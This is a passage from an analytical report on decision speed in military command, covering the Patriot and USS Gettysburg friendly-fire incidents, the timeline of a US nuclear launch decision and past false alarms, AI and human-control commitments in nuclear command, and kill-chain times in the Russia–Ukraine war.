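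TADMUS also tried to train teams. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analysed an experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School in California in which he had taken part. Six teams of five students played one calm and one stressful scenario before the training and another pair after it. Two teams were controls. Two learned to watch for overloaded colleagues, help them, and offer information before anybody asked. The other two had the same training, and each team's tactical action officer also gave regular summaries of the situation.

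The training significantly improved performance, while the level of stress had no conclusive effect. This does not show that stress is harmless, because an experiment with six teams could easily have missed a moderate effect, and students in a laboratory know that no lives are at stake.

The regular summaries save talk because team members then report only what contradicts them, but this also creates a risk. On the Vincennes, such a summary would have identified the aircraft as an F-14, and its value would have depended on whether the officer who suspected an airliner pressed the point.

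The programme later produced a self-paced computer trainer, which McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans to study displays and training together.

### Patriot in 2003: leaving the classification to software

Software seems an obvious remedy for errors like those on the Vincennes, because it does not lose track numbers or mix up distance and height. The US Army used it this way in Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The software classified targets by features such as speed, height and flight path, and could either fire automatically or leave the crew to approve the shot. The Army needed the system's speed against ballistic missiles, which leave almost no time for discussion.

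On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's transponder did not respond to the battery's query. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

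A British board of inquiry found that the programmers had used very broad criteria to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a landing aircraft could meet those criteria. The crew had trained to recognise general types of threat but had little practice at spotting false alarms. Part of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew less than they should have about other aircraft in the area. (Poor contact with headquarters also played a part when an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.) The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

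On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had mistaken an aircraft for a ballistic missile. Between the two incidents, an American F-16's instruments warned that a radar was locking on, and the pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles during the invasion, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. With so few real targets, even rare errors matter. If software recognised all nine missiles but mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 alarms would be false, or nearly a third. The Board found that crews operated Patriot largely automatically and had learned to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more control.

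Automation therefore changed where the error began. On the Vincennes, people misreported a height that the computer had right, whereas the Patriot crews accepted a wrong label from their software. Accepting the label was an example of automation bias, which can also affect officers who approve targets proposed by software. Telling the Patriot crews to be more sceptical would have had a limited effect, because they had about a minute and little other information to check the label against.

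### The Red Sea, 2024

From late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, fired missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. Western warships had to identify aircraft quickly under repeated attack. In February 2024 a German warship fired missiles at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake. According to Ubirata Online, they missed because of a fault in the ship's radar.

A more serious error came on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as the Vincennes, was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. American aircraft had just struck Houthi targets, the Houthis had responded, and the F/A-18 fighters defending the carrier were returning to it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser fired two missiles at two of these fighters between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The first missile hit, and the crew ejected. The second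 missed. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

Several problems coincided. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the team in the operations room did not understand the plan for the strike or for the aircraft's return, and was changing shifts as the fighters came back. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, the radar on an early-warning aircraft was faulty, and the cruiser's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the new shift did not know about this last fault, so the fighters appeared to them as unknown contacts. They should still have been able to tell from other information that the aircraft were friendly.

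The two cruisers failed in partly different ways. On the Vincennes, the sensors worked but people misreported their readings, whereas the Gettysburg's crew did not know their equipment was faulty. A TADMUS display might have reminded the Gettysburg's crew that their assessment rested on an assumption, but only if someone had told them, or entered into the display, that the identification system was down.

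In the operations rooms of both the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, a correct warning failed to change the decision. Someone on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft was a commercial flight. During the Gettysburg incident, people called for a cease-fire, but Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the calls were "ignored or not heard". The Navy's investigators found that the Gettysburg's captain had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover it. According to Task & Purpose, they also pointed to "physiological and psychological factors" among the sailors on watch. Many crews in the ship's group had been working long shifts on little sleep.

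The Navy now judges its own officers more strictly. In 1988 it accepted that Rogers had acted prudently on false reports. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) announced inquiries into four incidents during the carrier's deployment, and investigators called the one involving the Gettysburg preventable. They judged the decisions to shoot wrong given all the information available to the captain, but accepted that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited him.

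The Navy, as quoted by Janes, blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier's group, too little cohesion within that group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a superior is wrong. TADMUS had trained teams to support one another in much this way thirty years earlier. The Gettysburg's crew would have needed the habit before the first unknown contact appeared, because the two launches came within about a minute.

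## Nuclear warning: a decision limited by missile flight time

If nuclear missiles were on their way to the United States, the president would have about seven minutes to decide whether to fire back. Captain Rogers had about half as long on the Vincennes. The deadline depends on how fast the missiles fly, so reorganising the chain of command can't extend it much.

A missile launched from the far side of the world reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine nearer the coast in about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, divided the longer flight into steps.

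| Minutes after a Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | If their confidence is medium or high, staff call the president and the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, briefs the president |
| 10–17 | The president decides; between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars detect the missiles |
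| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order to the Pentagon's war room and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The war room sends the order to the crews |
| 20–22 | The crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

American land-based missiles cannot move, so they must all launch before minute 27 to escape. Launching them all takes 5 minutes, and the steps between the president's choice and the first launch take another 5, so the president must choose by minute 17. Detection, assessment, the call and the briefing take the first 10 minutes, which leaves 7 minutes for the decision. Total decision latency, from the satellite's first detection to the order reaching the crews, is about 19 minutes.

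Other estimates are similar. The Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, reports in its *Defense Primer* (2024) that analysts expect the president to have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that the launch process takes 2 minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for those on submarines. With a 30-minute flight, that leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for everything else, including the assessment and the briefing.

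An attack from a nearby submarine would leave too little time for this timetable. If the first warhead landed at minute 15 and the last steps still took 10 minutes, the president would have to decide by minute 5, when staff might still be placing the call. The staff would have to shorten several steps or accept that some forces would be lost.

### One person with the authority

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. By Blair's account, the chairman and about ten other senior people may join the call with the president, but they only listen unless the president asks for their views. Some have failed to join in time, in exercises and in real events.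 Once the president gives the order, the war room sends it directly to the crews.

The chain of command for a nuclear warning has almost no levels left to remove. The Pentagon's command centre may have to ask the secretary of defense before it calls the president, but it can skip that step if the secretary is unavailable. Giving authority to the air commander in Afghanistan in 2001 could have saved hours, but in a nuclear warning the remaining delay comes from getting information, passing it on and deciding.

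*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), which Congress requested from the Institute for Defense Analyses, therefore looked for ways to use the available minutes better. It recommended having senior advisers rehearse, keeping them connected, and putting military advice into language that an elected politician can follow. It also points out that the president can always decline to launch and wait for more information.

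### Three false alarms

American warning officers watch for an attack with satellites, which detect the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars, which track the missiles themselves. A fault or natural event that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) lists 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, or about two a week. In 1979 and 1980 only four events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. Officers had never convened the final type, a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

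One of the four took place on 9 November 1979, when warning screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, traces the alarm to software that simulated an attack during a computer test. The simulation reached the live display through a failure that NORAD's staff could not reproduce exactly. It was convincing because it had the pattern of an attack meant to destroy American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles (Wright, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, 2015).

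Ten fighters took off, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post left without the president. The alarm came into doubt because satellites had detected no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that this took six minutes. But according to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared on the screens that an attack was under way. These accounts are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, the people best placed to detect the error still believed the alarm around the time when, on Blair's timetable, someone would be briefing the president.

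On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. Strategic Air Command still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, because the aircraft would need every minute to escape a real attack.

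A faulty chip was randomly inserting the digit 2 into messages from NORAD. To test the lines, NORAD continually sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. It had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because staff were still working through the steps the conference had triggered.

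Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced the false alarm. The bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and installed a display of outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's warning should be compared with data directly from the sensors before the bombers were alerted.

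Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that during one of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of a Soviet attack. Brzezinski waited for confirmation. Odom, his military assistant, rang back to report 2,200 missiles, then rang again, a minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began shortly before three and the faulty chip produced twos and zeros, the only digits in 2,200.

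The third alarm was Soviet. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the alarm. Petrov recalled that 23 minutes passed before he could be certain nothing was coming.

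In the two American cases, officers could check a processed warning against the original sensors within minutes. Petrov could not do this because the sensors themselves were wrong. He needed the ground radars, which cannot detect missiles below the horizon and so would have picked up a real attack only later in its flight. American officers would face the same problem if their satellites raised a false alarm. On Blair's timetable, their radars might not confirm or rule out an attack until minute 15, two minutes before the president's deadline.

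Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was also less reliable than a radar check. The simulated attack of 1979 was large enough to have passed his test, and a country that wanted to kill an enemy's leaders might begin a real attack with only a few missiles.

Experts disagree about how reassuring these cases are. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war, but they also worried that officers searching for a computer fault might not have recognised a real attack. Chambers and colleagues note that staff identified every past false warning before it reached the president for a decision. They consider a mistaken decision during a real war the greater danger.

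The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. In the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. A test could easily have coincided with a fault. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles in an exercise, and Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that one missile's possible path covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

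### Launching early or being able to wait

Launching on warning means firing the land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. The best argument for it is that it deters attack, because an enemy who expects the silos to be empty when its warheads arrive has less to gain from attacking. Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option for this reason, although they say US policy does not rely on it. The main danger is that a president could start a nuclear war because of a false alarm, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Blair argued that building this option into war plans in the late 1970s weakened the earlier safeguard of confirming that an attack was real.

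Forces that survive a first strike let the president wait. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and in Blair's timeline they begin firing at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed. Waiting would also expose a false alarm, since no explosions would follow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who can start nuclear war* notes that any nuclear explosion on American soil would still be a catastrophe. But launching American missiles would not stop warheads already in flight. By waiting, the country risks losing its silos and, more seriously, the president or the communications needed to give an order. Chambers and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the command system as well as the weapons.

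Pre-delegation is a precaution against losing the president. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Supporters argue that an enemy could not then prevent retaliation by killing one person, so the president would feel less pressure to act before the warheads landed. But a commander with broken communications and little information might wrongly conclude that the conditions for using the weapons had been met. Iran's advance delegation in 2025 and 2026 covered conventional weapons, and a mistake with those would usually do far less harm.

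In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a partly automated system that could begin a retaliatory strike under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a deep bunker could then launch special rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos.

Perimeter could in principle have made the Soviet leadership more patient. A leader who doubted a satellite warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Perimeter also required evidence of nuclear explosions, which a false satellite signal like Petrov's would not have provided. But a few officers would have had to make the final decision while cut off from everyone else, relying largely on automatic sensors. Blair was uneasy about giving them so much responsibility in such an automated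 system. Secrecy also limited Perimeter's value as a deterrent, because it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it.

Survivable forces relieve this time pressure the most because they give the president time to find out whether the attack is real. Launching on warning leaves the seven-minute limit in place. Survivable forces need a protected way to pass on an order, and pre-delegation is one way to meet that need.

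### Newer missiles and AI

Some newer weapons make the assessment harder without shortening the flight much. A hypersonic glide vehicle, such as Russia's Avangard, separates from its rocket, flies lower than an ordinary ballistic warhead and can change course. Satellites can still detect the launch, but ground radars pick up the vehicle later, and its target remains uncertain for longer. A projected path like the one that alarmed officers in March 1980 would stay wide for more of the flight. Blair expected that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection, leaving no warning time.

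Military planners hope that AI can recover some of this time. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, suggested using it to automate data collection, speed up processing and share data with allies faster, according to War on the Rocks. In an invented example, if software let the warning teams report at minute 2 instead of minute 4, and every later step before the decision also came two minutes earlier, the president would have nine minutes instead of seven. The radars still could not detect the missiles until they came over the horizon, so the independent check would arrive no sooner.

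Warning before a launch could give leaders hours more to decide. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of enemy preparations, so that advisers can meet and develop options early. AI might help by finding patterns in large amounts of intelligence. But such a warning is a prediction, and it could tempt a government to strike first at weapons it believes the enemy is about to use.

AI can also shorten deliberation by drawing up options and recommending one. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive AI-generated lists of options that omit more creative solutions, and that automation bias may lead them to trust a system that is confident but wrong. Preparing options faster would help if the president used the time saved to ask questions. If the president simply decided sooner, there would be less time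 for the only step in which someone weighs whether to launch at all.

The June 1980 alarm also suggests letting officers see the data from each source separately. Officers found the error by comparing NORAD's processed warning with the original sensor data. Software that merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment could make this comparison harder if it hides the separate sources.

### Commitments to human control

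In 2022 France, Britain and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in critical actions concerning nuclear weapons, as SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) records. China and Russia have also affirmed the principle, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The wording of these commitments varies, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found no shared definition of terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control".

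Governments readily disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing it, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. A committee had passed the draft, which demanded human control and oversight of these systems, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). The United States voted against it.

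Diplomacy made little progress in 2026. In May a conference to review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), failed to address AI's connection with nuclear weapons. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers met in October but had published no results by November, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports. On 4 December, 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, but all nine of those states had boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

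Even a binding promise to keep a human in control of the launch might change little if it covered only the final decision. A president who took seven minutes to choose from options that software wrote, in response to a warning that software assessed, would still satisfy it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Arms Control Association therefore also proposes technical "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, and asks governments to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Of the two, only the change of plans would give the president more time.

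## Ukraine and Russia since 2022: two armies shortening their response times

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, the armies fighting in Ukraine had many steps they could remove, unlike staff who handle a nuclear warning, who have almost none left. Some Russian fire missions then took hours from sighting a target to the first shell. By 2026 both armies could often respond within minutes, yet the front has moved slowly since late 2023. That makes the war a hard test of John Boyd's claim that the side with the faster decision cycle wins.

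### What the published times measure

Officials and journalists use the term "kill chain" for several different intervals. Watling and Reynolds (2022), of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British research organisation, report in *Ukraine at War* what Ukrainian artillery crews told them about Russia's kill chain. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) adds the recollections of other Ukrainian soldiers who came under fire. *Adaptation Under Fire*, from the Washington research centre CEPA, uses Russian reports.

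The Ukrainian figures come from people with an interest in them. Méheut and Konovalova (2026) interviewed a battalion's chief of staff for their New York Times article, *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*. The Lowdown Blog (2025) quotes Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* (2025) reports figures from Denys Shmyhal, then the defence minister.

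| Army and date | Start and end of the interval | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2022 | A drone identifies a target; accurate shells land | 3–5 minutes | Watling and Reynolds |
| Russia, 2022 | Radar, microphones or radio direction-finding locate a target; inaccurate shells land | About 30 minutes | Watling and Reynolds |
| Russia, 2022 | Detection to artillery fire, as soldiers under fire remembered it | Nearly 3 hours | Kaushal and Cranny-Evans |
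| Russia, 2022 | Delay in artillery missions | Up to 4 hours | CEPA |
| Ukraine, before the Delta system | Detection to passing on the data for a strike | Up to 72 hours | The Lowdown Blog |
| Ukraine, 2025 | The same | About 2 minutes | The Lowdown Blog |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Software detects one item of equipment in a video | 2.2 seconds on average | Ukrainska Pravda |
| Ukraine, earlier in one battalion | A unit reports a position; the first artillery round leaves the gun | At least 20 minutes | Méheut and Konovalova |
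| Ukraine, 2026 in the same battalion | The same | 3–5 minutes | Méheut and Konovalova |

Myronenko's two-minute figure covers only the time until the data arrive, before anybody has aimed a weapon. He also seems to compare a worst case with a typical one, which would exaggerate the improvement. The soldiers who remembered a three-hour lag could not have known exactly when a Russian crew first saw them.

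The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* (2026) reported the battalion's artillery figure as one for drones. The distinction matters because shells fly much faster than small drones. According to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, a shell needs 75 seconds to reach a target 25 km away. A three-minute cycle at that range leaves 105 seconds for everything else, which RUSI considers close to the physical limit. A small drone flying at, say, 60 km an hour would need 10 minutes to reach a target 10 km away, though one already in the air nearby could arrive sooner. Decision latency excludes flight time, so an army could authorise drone strikes faster than artillery fire and still hit its targets later.

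The best Russian units of 2022 were already about as fast as the Ukrainian battalion is now. Some had been that fast in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and 2015, when Russian forces routinely struck within minutes, as Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe. They fought in small battalion groups that had their own guns and scouts, on a front small enough to saturate with drones. The method broke down when Russia tried it across a whole country. The change since 2022 therefore seems to be more in how many units can respond quickly on an ordinary day than in how fast the best units are.

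### How both armies saved time

Units responded much faster when they had their own drones. The Economist, summarising RUSI's research from 2022, reports that Russian units with their own drones struck within three to five minutes of detecting a target. Units that relied on drones from a higher headquarters took about half an hour and were less accurate. A battery with its own drone does not have to request one, wait behind other units or have somebody relay what the drone sees. It can also watch where its shells fall and correct its aim almost at once. But Ukraine lost about 90 per cent of the drones it used between February and July 2022, so keeping response times low required a large and steady supply.

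In early 2023 Russia began supplying its ground forces with large numbers of scout drones, according to CEPA. Russia also had Strelets, a rugged computer system that links observers with guns. Most Russian army units lacked or misused it in 2022, but *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023) describes it a year later as apparently the key to coordinating artillery fire.

Some newer weapons need no report from observer to gun. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft with an explosive charge, sees the target through its camera and steers the drone into it. Russia's Lancet, a larger attack drone, usually works with a scout called the Z-16. The scout can fly for four hours and the Lancet for only 40 minutes, so the scout finds a target and keeps it in view until the Lancet arrives. If the Lancet misses, the scout's operator orders another. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website,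 counted 777 Lancet strikes in 2023 and just over 1,800 in 2024, mostly against artillery. By 2026 small drones were causing about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties, according to The Kyiv Independent.

Ukraine's best-known answer to slow reporting is Delta, a digital map that troops open on a phone, tablet or computer. Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group, started it after 2014 because targets kept disappearing while reports passed along a chain of radio calls. The army resisted it for years and kept using paper maps. The defence ministry took it over in 2023 (CSIS, *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*) and made it compulsory at all levels in August 2025.

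In Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the mission that supports Ukraine, explains how crews share sightings of vehicles. Software called Avengers searches live drone video and flags a probable vehicle. A person checks the image and labels it only as precisely as the evidence allows, such as "howitzer" or just "unknown". The vehicle then appears on a shared map with its position, the time, a picture and the observer's name. Nearby crews see it at once and can message the observer to ask whether it is still moving. While one crew keeps watching, an analyst can refine the identification and an attack crew can check whether the vehicle is in range.

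Andreasen compares this with American units, where a crew may read coordinates over the radio and send a screenshot, and staff then retype the details into separate programs for the map, intelligence and artillery. Delta lets people work in parallel instead. It also keeps the history of each target, so a crew can avoid attacking a gun that somebody has already disabled.

Méheut and Konovalova watched one such attack from an underground command post. A frame on a screen turned red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the coordinates, and within minutes three attack drones were closing in. The first missed, so the officer sent its video and the strike location to drone teams from two other units, without anyone having to ask a higher headquarters to borrow them.

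Software can also take over in the last seconds of a flight. With "pixel lock", a person chooses the target and the drone then follows that patch of the image by itself, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. According to one account cited by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 43 per cent of FPV missions hit their targets and jamming defeats about 31 per cent.

Experienced pilots still prefer to steer by hand while they have a video feed, since they can pick a weak point or notice that the software has locked on to a bush. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling (2025) cites an officer who said that pixel lock greatly reduces effectiveness against most kinds of target. It works better against radio antennas and other objects with a regular outline. It saves no time on approval, because a person chooses the target before it starts. Andreasen reports that systems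 that search for, choose and attack targets entirely on their own remain uncommon.

### The approvals that remain

The two armies saved much of their time by cutting out relaying and retyping. Ukraine also moved the authority to approve strikes down the chain of command. By Andreasen's account, the commander responsible for an area can approve a strike there with any available weapon, and often delegates that right in advance to the people running the fight. Higher headquarters still set priorities, boundaries between units and restrictions on fire. They can monitor the fighting and redirect effort, but routine strikes do not need their approval.

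Such delegation is probably easier near the Ukrainian front than it was in Kabul or Mosul, because most civilians have left the most dangerous strip. Misidentification is still possible, and the software in the command post marked objects in orange when it could not classify them as friendly or hostile.

Russia started out more centralised. In 2022 many commanders refused to release guns from the artillery groups of brigades and divisions to the battalions that needed them. Secure radios were scarce and few replacements knew how to use the newest fire-control systems, so control passed to senior officers and staffs who did. Watling and Reynolds found that this slowed the kill chain. Shortages of skill and equipment were as much the cause as a preference for control. By 2023, according to research by Watling and Reynolds quoted in Sandboxx's *NATO can't ignore the Russian military's faster,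 more dangerous kill chain*, several drones were directly supporting commanders who already had authority to fire.

But freedom to fire gives subordinates less discretion than mission command does. RUSI's *The Russians' kill-chain is improving* quotes a 2022 finding that Russian leaders dislike giving subordinates "the context to exercise judgement". Watling describes Russian soldiers in 2025 creeping towards Ukrainian positions in groups of two to five, each with a radio round his neck, while a command post watches them by drone and tells them where to go. The communications link that speeds up strikes also lets a headquarters direct individual soldiers.

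Russia keeps its scarce missiles under higher commands. Its doctrine makes brigades and divisions responsible for the zone up to 40 km behind the enemy's front line, and corps or armies for the zone up to 200 km. The Iskander, a ballistic missile, belongs to the larger grouping above them. Central control is supposed to reserve such weapons for important targets, but in 2022 it often failed to. Russian forces fired an Iskander at a single howitzer and, by one account, three older ballistic missiles at a reconnaissance platoon. CEPA thinks Russia may since have attached some Iskander units to the artillery brigades of its armies, which would mean requests pass through one fewer level of command.

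Senior commanders also keep the decision to give up ground. When Ukrainian troops left the town of Avdiivka in February 2024, the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, announced that he had decided on the withdrawal. There is good reason to involve a senior officer, because a battalion that pulls back may expose a neighbouring unit's only supply road. But the enemy may cut off the battalion's retreat while its request goes up the chain of command, and a shared map does not shorten the time a general takes to accept the loss of a town.

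In Ukrinform's *Ukraine deploys unified drone command system in just two months*, the minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that Mission Control, part of Delta, replaced reports that took several hours to complete and send. Everyone from a battalion to the General Staff now sees the data at the same time. In Afghanistan, similar links tempted distant headquarters to intervene in individual strikes. Ukraine's commanders face the same temptation, but there are too many strikes each day for them to supervise more than a few.

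In 2025 Ukraine also began placing its brigades under permanent corps headquarters. Many had previously answered to temporary groupings. A corps that keeps the same brigades can learn what each can do, so less should need explaining in a crisis. Watling found the quality of brigades within the corps uneven, and suggested sending officers from weaker staffs to work in stronger ones. The structure was still changing in August 2026. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 26, 2026* (2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky announced two new formations in the Donetsk region under existing corps commanders, but did not explain how they would be organised. The formations could shorten the chain of command between a corps and the commander-in-chief, or add another level to it.

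### Boyd's claim about tempo

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Méheut and Konovalova that the side that decides faster "will have the advantage in the war". Boyd's argument was more complex. In his briefings, acting quickly and unpredictably is meant to confuse the opponent until its units stop working together. He gave most weight to orientation, because it shapes what people notice and which options occur to them. A commander who misreads the battle will only make mistakes sooner by deciding faster.

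The published response times measure how quickly an army can repeat a familiar task, such as spotting a vehicle and hitting it. They provide little evidence about orientation, so a fair test of Boyd's theory requires cases in which one side stopped understanding what was happening.

During the defence of Kyiv in 2022, Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of Aerorozvidka, used Delta, a digital battlefield map, to combine intelligence with tips from civilians who saw tanks pass their houses. Within days, Ukrainian troops were striking weak points in the Russian columns, and the Russians eventually retreated. Honchar has an obvious reason to credit Delta. Watling and Reynolds point out that the Russians were stuck on two main roads, with their artillery trapped behind their own traffic, a problem that had little to do with Delta. Still, the defenders understood the situation better than the attackers,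 whose plan did not fit it, and this looks like the kind of advantage Boyd described.

In an exercise at an American training centre in Germany, Andreasen writes, a platoon-sized Ukrainian element stopped a US armoured brigade. American crews often saw parts of the battle, but the information did not move through the brigade fast enough. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian drone teams did similar damage to NATO formations in simulated attacks. But the Ukrainians also had years of practice with drones and jamming that their opponents lacked, so it is unclear how much of their success came from faster decisions.

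A smaller case from the front fits Boyd's argument better. Near Pokrovsk in 2024, Russia brought in hundreds of drone operators whose aircraft used a radio frequency that Ukrainian jammers did not cover, and attacked a weak unit. According to a Ukrainian soldier cited by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, several villages had fallen by the time the defenders adapted. The new frequency gave the Russians time to advance while the defenders worked out a response, without any need for faster strikes. Even so, Russia gained only villages, and the Ukrainian defence recovered.

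Ukraine has tried to cause confusion on a larger scale. According to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2026), it carried out 365 medium-range strikes in the year to March 2026, a third of them in the last three months. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation, judged that the strikes put pressure on Russian command at every level and probably disrupted a spring offensive. This supports the idea that disrupting command gives an advantage, but the disruption may have come from the strikes' frequency and the damage they did rather than from faster Ukrainian decisions.

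### Why very fast strikes go with a slow front

In 2025 Russia captured 4,000 to 5,000 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine, and suffered more than 400,000 killed and wounded, according to Re: Russia. Neither side has managed a large-scale war of movement since late 2023. ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the "kill zone", where drones threaten anyone who moves, extended 15 to 25 km from the front line.

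One explanation for the static front, consistent with Boyd's claim, is that both armies sped up and neither got far enough ahead. The timing fits, because Russian Lancet strikes peaked for the year in August 2023, during Ukraine's counteroffensive, and Russia has since copied many of Ukraine's drone tactics. The explanation also resembles mathematical models in which two equally fast opponents end up level. But equal speed does not by itself produce a static front, since the front moved a great deal in early 2022, when both armies were slower.

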